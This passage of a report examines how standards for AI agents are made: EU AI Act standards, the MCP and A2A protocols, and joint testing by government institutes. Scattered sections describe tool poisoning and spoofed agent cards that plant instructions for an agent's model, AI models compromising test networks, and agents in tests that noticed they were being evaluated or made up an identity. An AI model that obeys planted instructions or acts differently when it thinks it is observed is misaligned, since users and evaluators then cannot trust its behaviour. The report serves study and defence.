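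Under the Omnibus, a type of high-risk system that is lawfully on sale before the new dates can stay on sale without meeting the new obligations, as long as its design does not change significantly. A supplier that replaces the model behind its agent might lose this exemption if a regulator counts the replacement as a significant change. The rule could give suppliers a reason to keep an older model in service, even when a newer one makes fewer mistakes.

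By October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested standards for the general-purpose models on which most agents run. It instead points companies to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted in under ten months with comments from industry and civil society. The code is detailed, but following it does not give a company the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

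### ETSI's security standard

ETSI, the third European standards body, moved faster on a narrower subject. In January 2025 the British government published a code of practice for the cyber security of AI. ETSI turned it into a Technical Specification by April and a full European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. The standard's 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Under one provision, which suits agents well, an AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that its function requires, and its developers and operators must assess the risks of granting them. A company would therefore have to justify letting one agent both read email and make payments.

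ETSI started from a finished text, much of which applied familiar security practice to AI, so work on subjects such as robustness may not go as quickly. EN 304 223 also does not give a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, which only had to take ETSI's work into account. Hallensleben (2025), who chaired JTC 21, listed ETSI among the partners of JTC 21's cybersecurity group.

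### Why the European standards were late

The people who write the standards mostly blame the difficulty of the subject. Amirifar and Collot, who work for CEN and CENELEC, wrote that some topics lacked maturity or scientific consensus. Smith, who edits several AI standards for SC 42, also said that no state of the art existed for some requirements, and that building consensus among so many participants takes time. Hallensleben counted about 200 experts from some 25 countries in JTC 21, and more than 1,000 at national level. The Commission gave a similar reason in its second request, calling the subject "technically complex and novel".

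The order in which the standards arrived fits this explanation. Quality management came first, after decades of practice with ISO 9001. Robustness is among the topics without a finished standard, and researchers still disagree about what to measure.

But the timetable would have been hard to meet even for an easy subject. The Commission's first request allowed 23 months. In October 2026, the Commission put the average time to develop a European standard at six years and proposed new rules to cut that to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). JTC 21 therefore had to work about three times as fast as usual, on a new subject, for a law that was still changing. If Digital Policy Alert's adoption date of 12 July 2026 is right, EN 18286 came out two years after the Official Journal published the AI Act. That is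 quick by European norms, but it would have left companies only three weeks before the original deadline, when the standard had not been cited and nine topics were still not covered.

The Commission's proposal would set clearer deadlines, allow wider use of specifications from outside the official bodies, and clarify when the Commission may use its own "common specifications" as a fallback. Parliament and the Council still have to approve it. There are complaints about openness as well as speed. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the drafting more open. Having a small group finish drafts in private may save months, but it makes that request harder to meet.

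### How far agents advance during drafting

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives 18 to 36 months as a common time from proposal to publication and concludes that such procedures cannot keep pace with agents. AI standards have tended towards the upper end of that range. At its October 2024 meeting, SC 42 moved three projects to a 36-month timetable and supported nine-month extensions for two others. The United Kingdom objected to two of the five changes. ISO/IEC 42001 took 38 months from project approval in October 2020 to publication in December 2023, after a year of preparatory study. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two-thirds of the way through those 38 months.

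The length of task that agents can complete is one measure of what changes in that time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. They reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised its task set in January 2026 and estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months for the period since 2023.

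If the length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) over T months. The table shows this factor for several drafting times.

| Drafting time | Example | Growth with 7-month doubling | Growth with 4.3-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | ETSI's security standard | 3 times | 7 times |
| 18 months | ITU's lower figure | 6 times | 18 times |
| 36 months | ITU's upper figure | 35 times | 330 times |
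| 38 months | EN 18286, from first request to publication | 43 times | 460 times |

If agents can handle one-hour tasks when a 36-month project begins, by the end they could handle tasks of about 35 hours at the slower rate, which is most of a working week. At the faster rate, they could handle tasks of 330 hours, or roughly two months of full-time work. A committee that began by assuming a person would check the agent's work every hour would then be publishing a standard for a very different product.

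The calculation assumes that the trend continues, and small differences in the doubling time have large effects over three years. It also uses a success rate of 50%, which would be too low for a payment system. Agents can complete only much shorter tasks at the reliability a safety standard would require. An agent that can work for longer is not automatically more dangerous, though it can do more between human checks.

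Tests of hacking ability show the same problem without extrapolation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

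Some conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody defended the network during the attack, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But the institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The result shows how quickly a fixed test can stop being informative, though it does not show that the models could take over a well-staffed company's network. At most 35 weeks separated the two results, less than the default 38 weeks of voting and comment periods for an International Standard. If a threshold based on the institute's hardest network had gone to its first ballot in April, models would have passed that threshold before the last ballot closed.

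### Whether process standards age more slowly

Process standards should last longer, for the same reason that they work better when models are updated. A requirement to reassess risks after a significant change applies to both a chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026. For example, SC 42 wrote most of ISO/IEC 42001 before language models became popular, yet a company that sells agents can still follow every clause. ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, has aged faster because new kinds of system need new terms.

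However, ISO/IEC 42001 lasts partly because it specifies so little. Two certified travel companies might let their agents make payments for the first time. Each would have to reassess the risks if it considered the new tool a significant change. One might accept a 1 in 100 rate of wrong bookings and the other 1 in 10,000, and both could keep their certificates.

The European experience also counts against relying on ISO/IEC 42001 alone. BSI (2026) compared it with what Article 17 of the AI Act requires of suppliers. BSI found nothing in it that corresponds to the duties to report serious incidents and communicate with the authorities, and only process-level requirements for testing each AI system, with controls that the company can choose. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits when companies need a second standard, but the Commission also insisted on a separate one. EN 18286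 then took as long to write as ISO/IEC 42001 had, so even if a process standard stays useful for years, it may not be ready by the date a regulator needs it.

Auditors also have to keep up. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, did not appear until 2025. Management system certificates usually last three years, with annual audits. At the rates above, the length of task that agents can complete would grow by a factor of three to seven between audits, and a supplier could replace its model more than once. The auditor might see the retests only after customers had used the new version for months.

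## Industry protocols for agents, 2024 to 2026

Companies had working specifications for agents before the formal committees took up the subject. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024, and Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in April 2025. MCP connects an agent to tools such as a fare database or a calendar. A2A lets one agent hand a task to another agent, which may be run by a different company. Both are interoperability standards. They set the format of messages and some rules about permission, and leave nearly everything about an agent's behaviour to the companies that build it.

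### One tool call under MCP

An MCP exchange has two sides: the client, which is part of the AI application, and the server, which belongs to whoever offers the tool. Suppose an airline runs a server with a tool for searching fares. Under the July 2026 version of the protocol, set out in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a call has five steps:

1. The client asks the server which tools it has.
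2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. It also tells the client how long it may reuse this list (five minutes in the specification's example).
3. The client passes the list to the language model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs, such as two airports and a date.
4. The client sends the server a numbered request with the tool's name and the inputs. The request also carries the protocol version and the name of the client software, but not the name of the traveller.
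5. The server runs the tool and returns text, images or structured data, with a flag that marks errors. If the date is in the past, the error message can explain this, and the model can correct the date and try again.

If a server needs a person's input to finish, such as a confirmation, it returns a request for that input, and the client sends the original call again with the answer attached. TinyFish's *The protocol learned to stop and ask* pointed out that this second call is a retry. It also quoted guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no further effect. A carelessly written server could therefore charge twice for the same ticket.

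Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, and the client "should" ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. In internet specifications, "should" is weaker than "must" because an implementer may depart from it for a good reason. A client that buys tickets without asking for confirmation can therefore still comply with MCP. Most of the mandatory security requirements apply to servers, which must check inputs, control access and limit how often clients call them. A server can label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the client must not trust the label unless it trusts the server.

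### How MCP handles permission

Authorisation is optional in MCP, but servers that use it over the web should follow Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), which builds on OAuth. The client first sends a request without credentials. The server refuses it and points the client to an authorisation server, which issues permissions. The client then opens a browser window, where the user logs in and approves the permissions the request needs. The client receives a token, which works like a temporary key, and attaches it to every later request. If the agent later needs wider permission, the server refuses again and the user can approve the addition.

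The client must specify which server a token is for, and that server may not accept or forward any other token. This stops a fare-search server from using a token issued for the traveller's email. It also means that a server needs a new token to call another server. If the fare server calls a hotel's server, MCP does not define how the new token should show which traveller began the request.

The permissions are labels that each server chooses, such as one for reading files and another for writing them. A $500 limit on a fare would have to come from the server's own design or from a payment scheme like Mastercard's.

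### One task under A2A

An agent that accepts work over A2A publishes an agent card, a file that other agents can usually find at a fixed web address. The card gives the agent's name, version, address and skills, and can list the credentials it requires. The client agent reads the card, obtains credentials by a method that A2A does not specify, and sends a message. In one example in the A2A specification, the client asks for a flight without naming any cities. The receiving agent opens a task, gives it an identifier, marks it as needing input and asks where the traveller wants to go. The client replies with San Francisco and New York and includes the identifier so that the reply joins the same task. When the work is done, the receiving agent marks the task as completed and attaches the result.

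An agent can also pause a task to ask for permission. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, an agent project that Cisco started, gives the example of an agent that pauses before it restarts a live payments service. The client can approve, negotiate or refuse. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request to that agent, so a request can go through several agents before it reaches a person.

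Ghumare's (2026) developer guide, *A2A v1.0*, described the remote agent as opaque because the client does not see its tools, memory, model or plan. The client has to rely on the agent's card, and the specification describes a skill as something the agent "is likely to succeed at" but attaches no success rate or test. Ghumare also noted that A2A has no standard registry of agents and leaves payment to a separate protocol.

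Earlier, four matters stood out as things a standard for agents could settle. The two protocols cover them unevenly.

| Question | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the agent act for? | Optional token, tied to one server | Credentials that the other agent's card asks for, if any |
| What may it do? | Permissions that each server defines | Each agent's own policy |
| How was it tested? | Not covered | Not covered |
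| Who can stop it? | A person should be able to refuse a call; an extension lets clients cancel long tasks | The client can ask to cancel a task that has not ended |

Both projects have conformance tests, but these check only whether software sends and accepts the right messages. An agent that booked the wrong flight would still pass if its messages were correctly formatted.

### Who runs the protocols and who pays

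Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. In December, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up with OpenAI and the payments company Block. InfoQ's *OpenAI and Anthropic Donate AGENTS.md and Model Context Protocol* (2025) described the foundation as a directed fund under the Linux Foundation. A2A moved into the Agentic AI Foundation on 17 August 2026, so one organisation now hosts both protocols.

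Companies fund the Agentic AI Foundation through membership fees. A platinum place costs an existing Linux Foundation member $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board, which has a say in the budget and the choice of new projects (Agentic AI Foundation, *Members*). American companies hold all eight platinum places: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nalley, who wrote *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) as the board's chair, also worked for Amazon Web Services. Gold members pay $200,000 for the right to nominate someone for a shared seat. Universities, charities and government bodies can join free but have no vote.

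The foundation's announcements name 40 gold members up to May 2026. If all paid the standard fee, they would contribute $8 million, compared with $2.8 million from the platinum members, who have far more say on the board. However, the protocols are written by maintainers, not the board, through public proposals.

Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported that the Agentic AI Foundation, by its own count, had grown from fewer than 40 members at launch to more than 250 in August. The starting figure looks too low, because the launch announcement, published in TelecomTV's *Linux Foundation announces the formation of the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF)*, listed 49 members.

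Chinese companies take part, though not at the top membership tier. Huawei and Lenovo joined the Agentic AI Foundation as gold members in February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Huawei's phone assistant, Celia, uses A2A to hand tasks to agents inside apps (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). Tencent is connecting WeChat to phone assistants in the same way, so that users can ask the assistant to send a message or start a call. China is also writing its own protocol, but its largest phone and messaging companies have evidently not waited for it.

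### How quickly they spread

When the July version came out, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software libraries. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. Downloads overstate the number of users because automated systems often fetch the same library each time they rebuild a program. The number of servers is a better guide, and Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) put it at more than 10,000 in December 2025. MCP therefore took about 13 months to go from first release to wide use, roughly a third of the time SC 42 took to write ISO/IEC 42001.

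There is less evidence that A2A is used. More than 150 organisations support the protocol, but a company can support it without using it. The Huawei and cloud products show that some companies do run it, though the foundation that reported them also promotes the protocol. The stable version 1.0 came out on 12 March 2026, 11 months after launch.

### Weaknesses and repairs

MCP's first version had no authorisation framework. The second, in March 2025, added one based on OAuth. The June 2025 version came with the project's first page of security advice (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In November 2025 the maintainers improved how clients find the right authorisation server and let clients request permissions in stages.

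The July 2026 version dealt with an attack that MCP's design makes more likely. One client may connect to dozens of servers, each with its own authorisation server, and an attacker who controls one of them can try to trick the client into handing over a login code meant for another. Clients must now check which authorisation server sent a reply whenever the reply includes that information. According to the MCP project, this check adds little overhead. Credentials from one authorisation server also no longer work with another.

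Tool descriptions pose a harder problem. The model has to read them to choose a tool, so a malicious server can hide instructions in them. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this attack in April 2025 and called it tool poisoning. Authorisation does not prevent it, because the user may have approved the server. A client can show the descriptions to the user or accept only approved servers, but MCP has no reliable way to separate a description from an instruction.

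A2A had similar trouble with agent cards. Ghumare described two attacks that researchers at Palo Alto Networks had identified. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, or plant instructions in the card's text for the client's model to read. Version 0.3 of A2A added digital signatures in July 2025, and version 1.0 specified how to make and check them. Agents do not have to sign their cards. A signature reveals whether somebody has altered a card, but a signed card can still come from an untrustworthy company or contain planted instructions.

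### Work at the IETF and the W3C

The IETF is working on several of the gaps the protocols leave. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, which lapses after six months unless its writers renew it. A draft has no official standing until a working group adopts it, so the number of drafts is a poor measure of progress. One participant in the OAuth working group's meeting on 1 June 2026 had asked Claude to find the drafts on agents and delegation, and it found 32 from the previous six months (minutes in IETF, 2026). Seven dealt with the mechanics of delegation alone, and the group discussed how to decide which to take up.

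*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) has got further, and by September the WIMSE working group, which deals with software identity, had adopted the draft. It proposes identifying agents with existing standards instead of inventing new ones, and its writers include engineers from Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The July version was intended as an "informational" document, so if it kept that status, it would be published as advice, not as a standard.

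The IETF formed a working group in October on discovery, meaning how a client finds an agent and learns what it offers. It had discussed the proposal in Vienna in July without approving it. According to the IETF's minutes, one participant argued that the group needed to define trust before discovery. The approved charter in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covers how a client can find out an agent's public properties.

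A proposal for an IETF group on communication between agents has gone more slowly. Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, reported that participants in Vienna favoured forming a group by 154 to 51 in a show of hands but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. Hayes treated this as a decision to create the group, but the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe the shows of hands as non-binding. Raggett told a W3C mailing list that the group would probably use A2A as the baseline for its protocol, so the IETF might end up revising an industry specification.

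| Work | Subject | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Kasselman and colleagues | Identity and permissions of agents | Adopted by the WIMSE working group |
| Discovery of Agents With Names | Finding agents | Working group with an approved charter |
| Web Bot Auth | Proof of who runs an automated visitor to a website | Working group |
| Agent Communication Protocols | Messages between agents | Proposed group, no charter found |
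| 32 drafts counted in June | Delegation, identity, discovery and audit | OAuth group still deciding what to take up |
| W3C AI Agent Protocol Community Group | Communication between agents | Community group, whose reports are not W3C standards |

Web Bot Auth comes closest to addressing the airline's problem of an unfamiliar buyer. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) explained that it lets automated software prove its identity to a website cryptographically. The proof would identify the company or product behind the agent, but not the traveller who sent it. Flanagan also found less duplication between the IETF and the W3C than the number of groups suggests.

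### Identity work at the OpenID Foundation and FIDO

The OpenID Foundation maintains OpenID Connect, the login standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. MCP clients must support the standard's method for finding authorisation servers. In an October 2025 white paper, the foundation concluded that existing standards work well when an agent stays within one organisation, but less well when agents cross between organisations, act after the user has left, or pass authority to other agents. The OAuth group's many drafts are meant to address much the same problems.

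DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposed adding the OpenID Foundation's digital credential formats to A2A, so that an agent could prove it held a qualification issued by a third party. Once a test laboratory had an agreed test, it could use the same method to vouch for an agent's failure rate.

FIDO's existing standards concern the person more than the agent. A passkey can show that the account holder was present and approved a login, but not what the agent does afterwards. Shikiar's three requirements for agents that buy things would extend FIDO's work toward covering the agent's actions.

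### Private standards for safety and security

Two private schemes deal more directly with agents' behaviour. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software flaws, published a list of ten risks for agents. The risks include attackers redirecting an agent's goal, misuse of tools, excessive permissions, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to others. The list gives developers examples of each risk and ways to reduce it. It is not a test, and OWASP does not certify anyone against it.

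Companies can earn a certificate under AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched in July 2025. It sets requirements on security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Outside auditors check a company's controls, and testers try to make the agent fail, for example by getting it to leak data or follow planted instructions. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. At the rates METR measured, the length of tasks agents can complete would grow by about 35% to 60% between quarterly tests, far less than between the annual audits for ISO/IEC 42001.

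The start-up also sells insurance for agents, much as fire insurers once backed Underwriters Laboratories. Claims would make its policies more expensive, so it has a reason to want strict tests, but it also earns more if many companies pass. No government or formal standards body checks whether the tests are hard enough, so customers have to rely on the auditors and on the insurer's interest in avoiding claims.

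### For and against de facto standards

Speed is the obvious advantage of company specifications. MCP went through five versions in 20 months, less time than ISO and IEC allow for a single version. Developers also find mistakes by running the software. The MCP maintainers put a feature for long-running tasks in the core specification in November 2025, then redesigned it and moved it to an extension after problems appeared in use. They locked the July 2026 text ten weeks before release so that developers could test it. Fast releases and testing in use similarly helped TCP/IP beat OSI.

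Rapid change in protocols causes problems for developers who build on them. Version 1.0 of A2A broke software written for version 0.3, and the July version of MCP also broke older software. The MCP maintainers have since promised to wait at least 12 months between declaring a feature outdated and removing it. This makes MCP more predictable but slows the removal of unsafe features.

The objection that vendors control the protocols is weaker than it was when Anthropic and Google each owned one. Competitors now sit on the same board, and anyone can copy the specifications and start a rival version. But a rival would have few users at first, and the companies with guaranteed seats all sell agents or services that agents use. Consumer groups, airlines and governments can comment on proposals, but none has a guaranteed vote. ISO also gives companies plenty of influence, though a national body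 at least has to hear from other interest groups before it votes.

The most serious complaint is that safety came late. MCP had no authorisation framework for its first four months, and after five versions authorisation is still optional and human approval only recommended. A formal committee would not necessarily have done better, since the IEEE had to replace its original security for Wi-Fi. Companies also had no formal standard for agents that they could have used in November 2024.

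However, wide adoption makes late repairs harder. The maintainers want authorisation servers to identify themselves in every reply, which would close the remaining gap in the July protection. Many servers do not do this yet, so the specification only recommends it and leaves the requirement to a future version. A rule that a person must approve every payment would meet more resistance, because it would slow agents down without improving compatibility for companies.

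## Joint testing of agents by government institutes, 2024 to 2026

Neither the formal AI standards nor the industry protocols set a maximum failure rate for agents. To set one, a committee would first need a repeatable way to measure failures. Suppose a standard allowed a payment agent one wrong payment in 100. If one laboratory measured an agent's error rate at 0.5% and another measured the same agent at 2%, the supplier could go to the first laboratory, and customers would learn very little from the certificate. A stricter limit would not help, because the laboratories would still be counting different things.

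The Vickers hardness test avoids this problem by fixing each step of the measurement. People who test agents have no comparable agreement on which tasks to use, how many attempts to allow, which tools to provide or who grades the result. ISO/IEC 42001 did not need such an agreement because it leaves the choice of test to each company.

### The network and its change of name

Government institutes from nine countries and the European Union have been working towards such an agreement. They launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with its *Mission statement* (2024). The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their institutes are technical bodies, and the network is not a standards body.

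In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. In *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the UK government attributed the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The US centre had dropped "safety" from its own name six months earlier, so the new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. The name also describes the network's work fairly well, since the members have concentrated on how to measure AI systems and have not tried to decide how much risk is acceptable.

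China is not a member of the network, and no Chinese institute took part when the network tested agents in Mandarin. But China takes part in ISO and IEC's subcommittee SC 42, so it would have a say over the network's methods if somebody proposed them there.

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* that the members agreed testers should state in advance what they want to find out, report their uncertainty, and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The members had not settled how to test a whole AI system rather than just a model. This is a large gap for agents, because an agent is a model plus its tools and permissions.

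The network completed its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in time for a meeting in Seoul in July. It advises testers to run each test item several times, check AI graders against human judgements on a sample of answers, and tune prompts on questions that don't count towards the final score. The document leaves out tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It mostly covers tests of what a model can do, and leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. A safety standard would need both kinds of test, because an agent that can refuse a fraudulent request may still carry it out.

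### The 2025 exercise on agents

The members had already tested agents in their third joint exercise, and the network published the findings in July 2025. The first exercise was in November 2024, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

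*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The list of participants includes every member except the United States. The United States still had some involvement, since the exercise used the US centre's version of one set of hacking tasks, and the Australian government listed the country among those at the July meeting.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The testers gave two models the same 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Seah and colleagues did not name the models, but Model A was larger than Model B, and only Model B's weights were openly available. Each model attempted each task once in each language, using simulated tools so that a mistake could not harm anyone.

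The rule for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, the agent passed only by refusing outright. If the user made an innocent request but a file contained planted instructions, the agent had to do the job without obeying them. Other requests were innocent but risky. For example, when a user asked the agent to post several tweets, one containing a password, the agent could pass by leaving the password out. Human annotators decided whether each attempt passed.

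Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the previous exercise, which tested conversation, the best results reached about 99%. The models and tasks were different, so the lower scores here are only a rough sign that safety is harder to achieve in agents.

An agent could fail a test by doing harm, refusing an innocent request or being unable to work the tools. About 30% of innocent tasks in English failed in execution. When the user was innocent, both models passed more often in Farsi than in English, even if an attacker had planted instructions. Canada's team suspected that the models were worse at following planted instructions in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A pass rate that combines safety and competence could therefore lead a buyer to think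 an agent is more or less safe than it is.

Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. In the English tests, the annotators found at least two cases for Model A and five for Model B. One agent made up an identity for a social security application, then advised the user to use such simulations responsibly. Agents that recognise a test may behave differently with real customers.

### How the set-up changed the scores

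The United Kingdom led a second set of tests, on hacking, with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) described the Office's role. In each task, the agent had to break into a system or decode a file to find a hidden string of text. The testers gave two openly released models, E and F, ten attempts at each of 79 tasks from a collection called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. They then changed one setting at a time. The table also includes the grading results from the fraud and leakage tests.

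| Choice | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cybench in place of Intercode | Model E's success rate was 10.5%, not 67.5%; Model F's was 8.2%, not 56.5% |
| Length limit | 5 million tokens (pieces of text) in place of 2.5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Tools | No tool for running Python, or none for typing system commands | A slight fall in success |
| Randomness of the model's word choice | From a low to a high setting | Model E's average Intercode score fell by 39%; Model F changed little |
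| Grader | An AI model in place of a person | A different verdict on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and language |

The tools mattered less than one might expect because agents without the Python tool ran Python through the system's command line, as the testers had left it installed on the machine. This took far more text. On Intercode, usage rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A tester with a smaller budget might have stopped many of those attempts early and recorded them as failures. The test would also have been harder if the testers had removed Python from the machine.

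How testers count repeated attempts can matter more than how many they allow. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If one success in ten attempts is enough, those tasks alone give it a score of 57%. If it has to succeed all ten times, it can score at most 43% on the same attempts. The lenient rule suits a test of whether an agent could help a criminal, who can keep trying, but customers would want the strict rule for an agent that books flights.

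Some failures were the testers' fault. One Intercode task named a file that did not exist, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages found signs of problems with the test machine in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A better agent could probably have worked around most of these problems, but the scores may still understate what the models could do.

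The two AI judges in the fraud and leakage tests were usually more lenient than people, although both were stricter in Mandarin. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the human annotators failed it for partial compliance, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished. In another case the judges classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as innocent. People also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it.

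Canada's analysis puts Model A's pass rate in English at 57.1% and France's puts it at 60%, with no explanation for the difference.

### One agent, two pass rates

Larger gaps can easily arise. Suppose institutes X and Y examine the same record of an agent attempting 156 tasks. X uses human graders and counts every task, while Y uses a lenient AI judge and leaves out tasks that nobody could assess because a tool broke.

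| What the agent did | Tasks | Institute X | Institute Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaved safely | 70 | Pass | Pass |
| Completed a harmful task | 50 | Fail | Fail |
| Began a harmful task, then paused to ask a question | 20 | Fail | Pass |
| Could not continue because a tool broke | 16 | Not a pass, but in the total | Left out |
| Pass rate | | 70 of 156, or 45% | 90 of 140, or 64% |

If the standard required 60%, the agent would pass in one country and fail in the other. Changing only the grader would raise X's figure to 58%, and changing only the treatment of broken tools would raise it to 50%. The 2025 exercise used both ways of counting, keeping all tasks in the total for pass rates but leaving out the unassessable ones when comparing graders.

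Chance would add to the gap if each institute ran the agent itself. If every task had the same 45% chance of a pass, the results of two single runs of 156 tasks would be within 11 percentage points of each other about 95% of the time. The difference would be smaller if the agent handled most tasks the same way every time. Mutual recognition, under which countries accept one another's test results, would therefore need rules on grading and repetition as well as a shared set of tasks.

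### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published guidance for companies while these questions were still open. Its digital ministry, MDDI, announced the framework at Davos on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and called it the first in the world to give a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The framework's duties fall mainly on organisations that deploy agents.

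The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, sorts these duties into four groups. Under the first, a company should assess what could go wrong before deployment and give the agent only the tools and data it needs. Each agent should have its own identity, and users should not be able to give it more authority than they have themselves. The second concerns accountability. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments, and the company should audit those approvals, because staff who supervise a reliable system tend to stop checking it.

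The third group covers technical controls, including testing before release and monitoring afterwards. The last covers users, who should know what the agent can do and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who work with agents should also get training, partly so that they keep the skills the agent takes over.

The testing advice resembles the lessons of the joint exercise. IMDA recommends checking every step of an agent's work as well as the final result, repeating tests on varied data, and using different graders for different parts of the job. It also recommends testing agents together, which the joint exercise did not do. The framework does not specify a number of repetitions or a minimum pass rate. Its testing section refers to IMDA's earlier kit for testing language-model applications and to tools from Microsoft and Amazon, but does not cite the joint exercise, even though Singapore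 led the fraud tests. MDDI said that IMDA was writing separate guidelines for testing agents.

IMDA updated the framework after four months. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reported that version 1.5 drew on feedback from more than 60 companies and added case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, so both American and Chinese companies have found some use for it. The case studies can give other companies practical examples, but they are weak evidence that the framework makes agents safer. There is little sign so far that other governments have adopted it.

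### From shared tests to formal standards

No formal standard appears to contain the network's test methods yet. The nearest candidate is ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026 for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. IMDA and EnterpriseSG called it the first international standard of its kind in *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026). They said it built on Singapore's own testing tools, but they did not mention the joint exercises. *Singapore Puts Forward New International Standard of Testing for Generative AI Systems*, by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, lists it as "AWI TS", an approved project for a Technical Specification. If it takes as long as SC 42's specification on handing control to a person, it will appear in about 2029.

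The European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires evaluations to be reproducible and to reflect real-world conditions. This matches the network's principles, but the code is not a formal standard, and a company can meet its requirements with many different tests.

The main argument for letting institutes lead is speed. They can run a test without a ballot, and the network published results from three joint exercises within 34 weeks of its launch, which is less time than the default voting and comment periods for one International Standard. Running the tests also exposed faults, such as the misnamed file and the lenient judges, that a committee might have missed if it had only discussed a draft.

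The network has been slower to turn results into guidance. It published its first guidance document 20 months after the launch, and the document did not cover agents. In the year after the third exercise, the network published mainly guidance and blog posts, and apparently no fourth joint test.

The objection to relying on the institutes is that few countries have a say in what they decide. The network has ten members, while the SC 42 meeting in Singapore in April 2026 was expected to draw more than 35 national bodies, including those of the United States and China. A government outside the network has no vote on its methods and no right to an answer if it objects. The members' agreement on broad principles is also weaker than the consensus that ISO and IEC require on a specific text. The network's limited membership could matter in trade, because it would make it hard to meet the WTO's principle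 of openness. A country that based a product rule on the network's tests might have to defend the rule without the legal presumption that an international standard provides.

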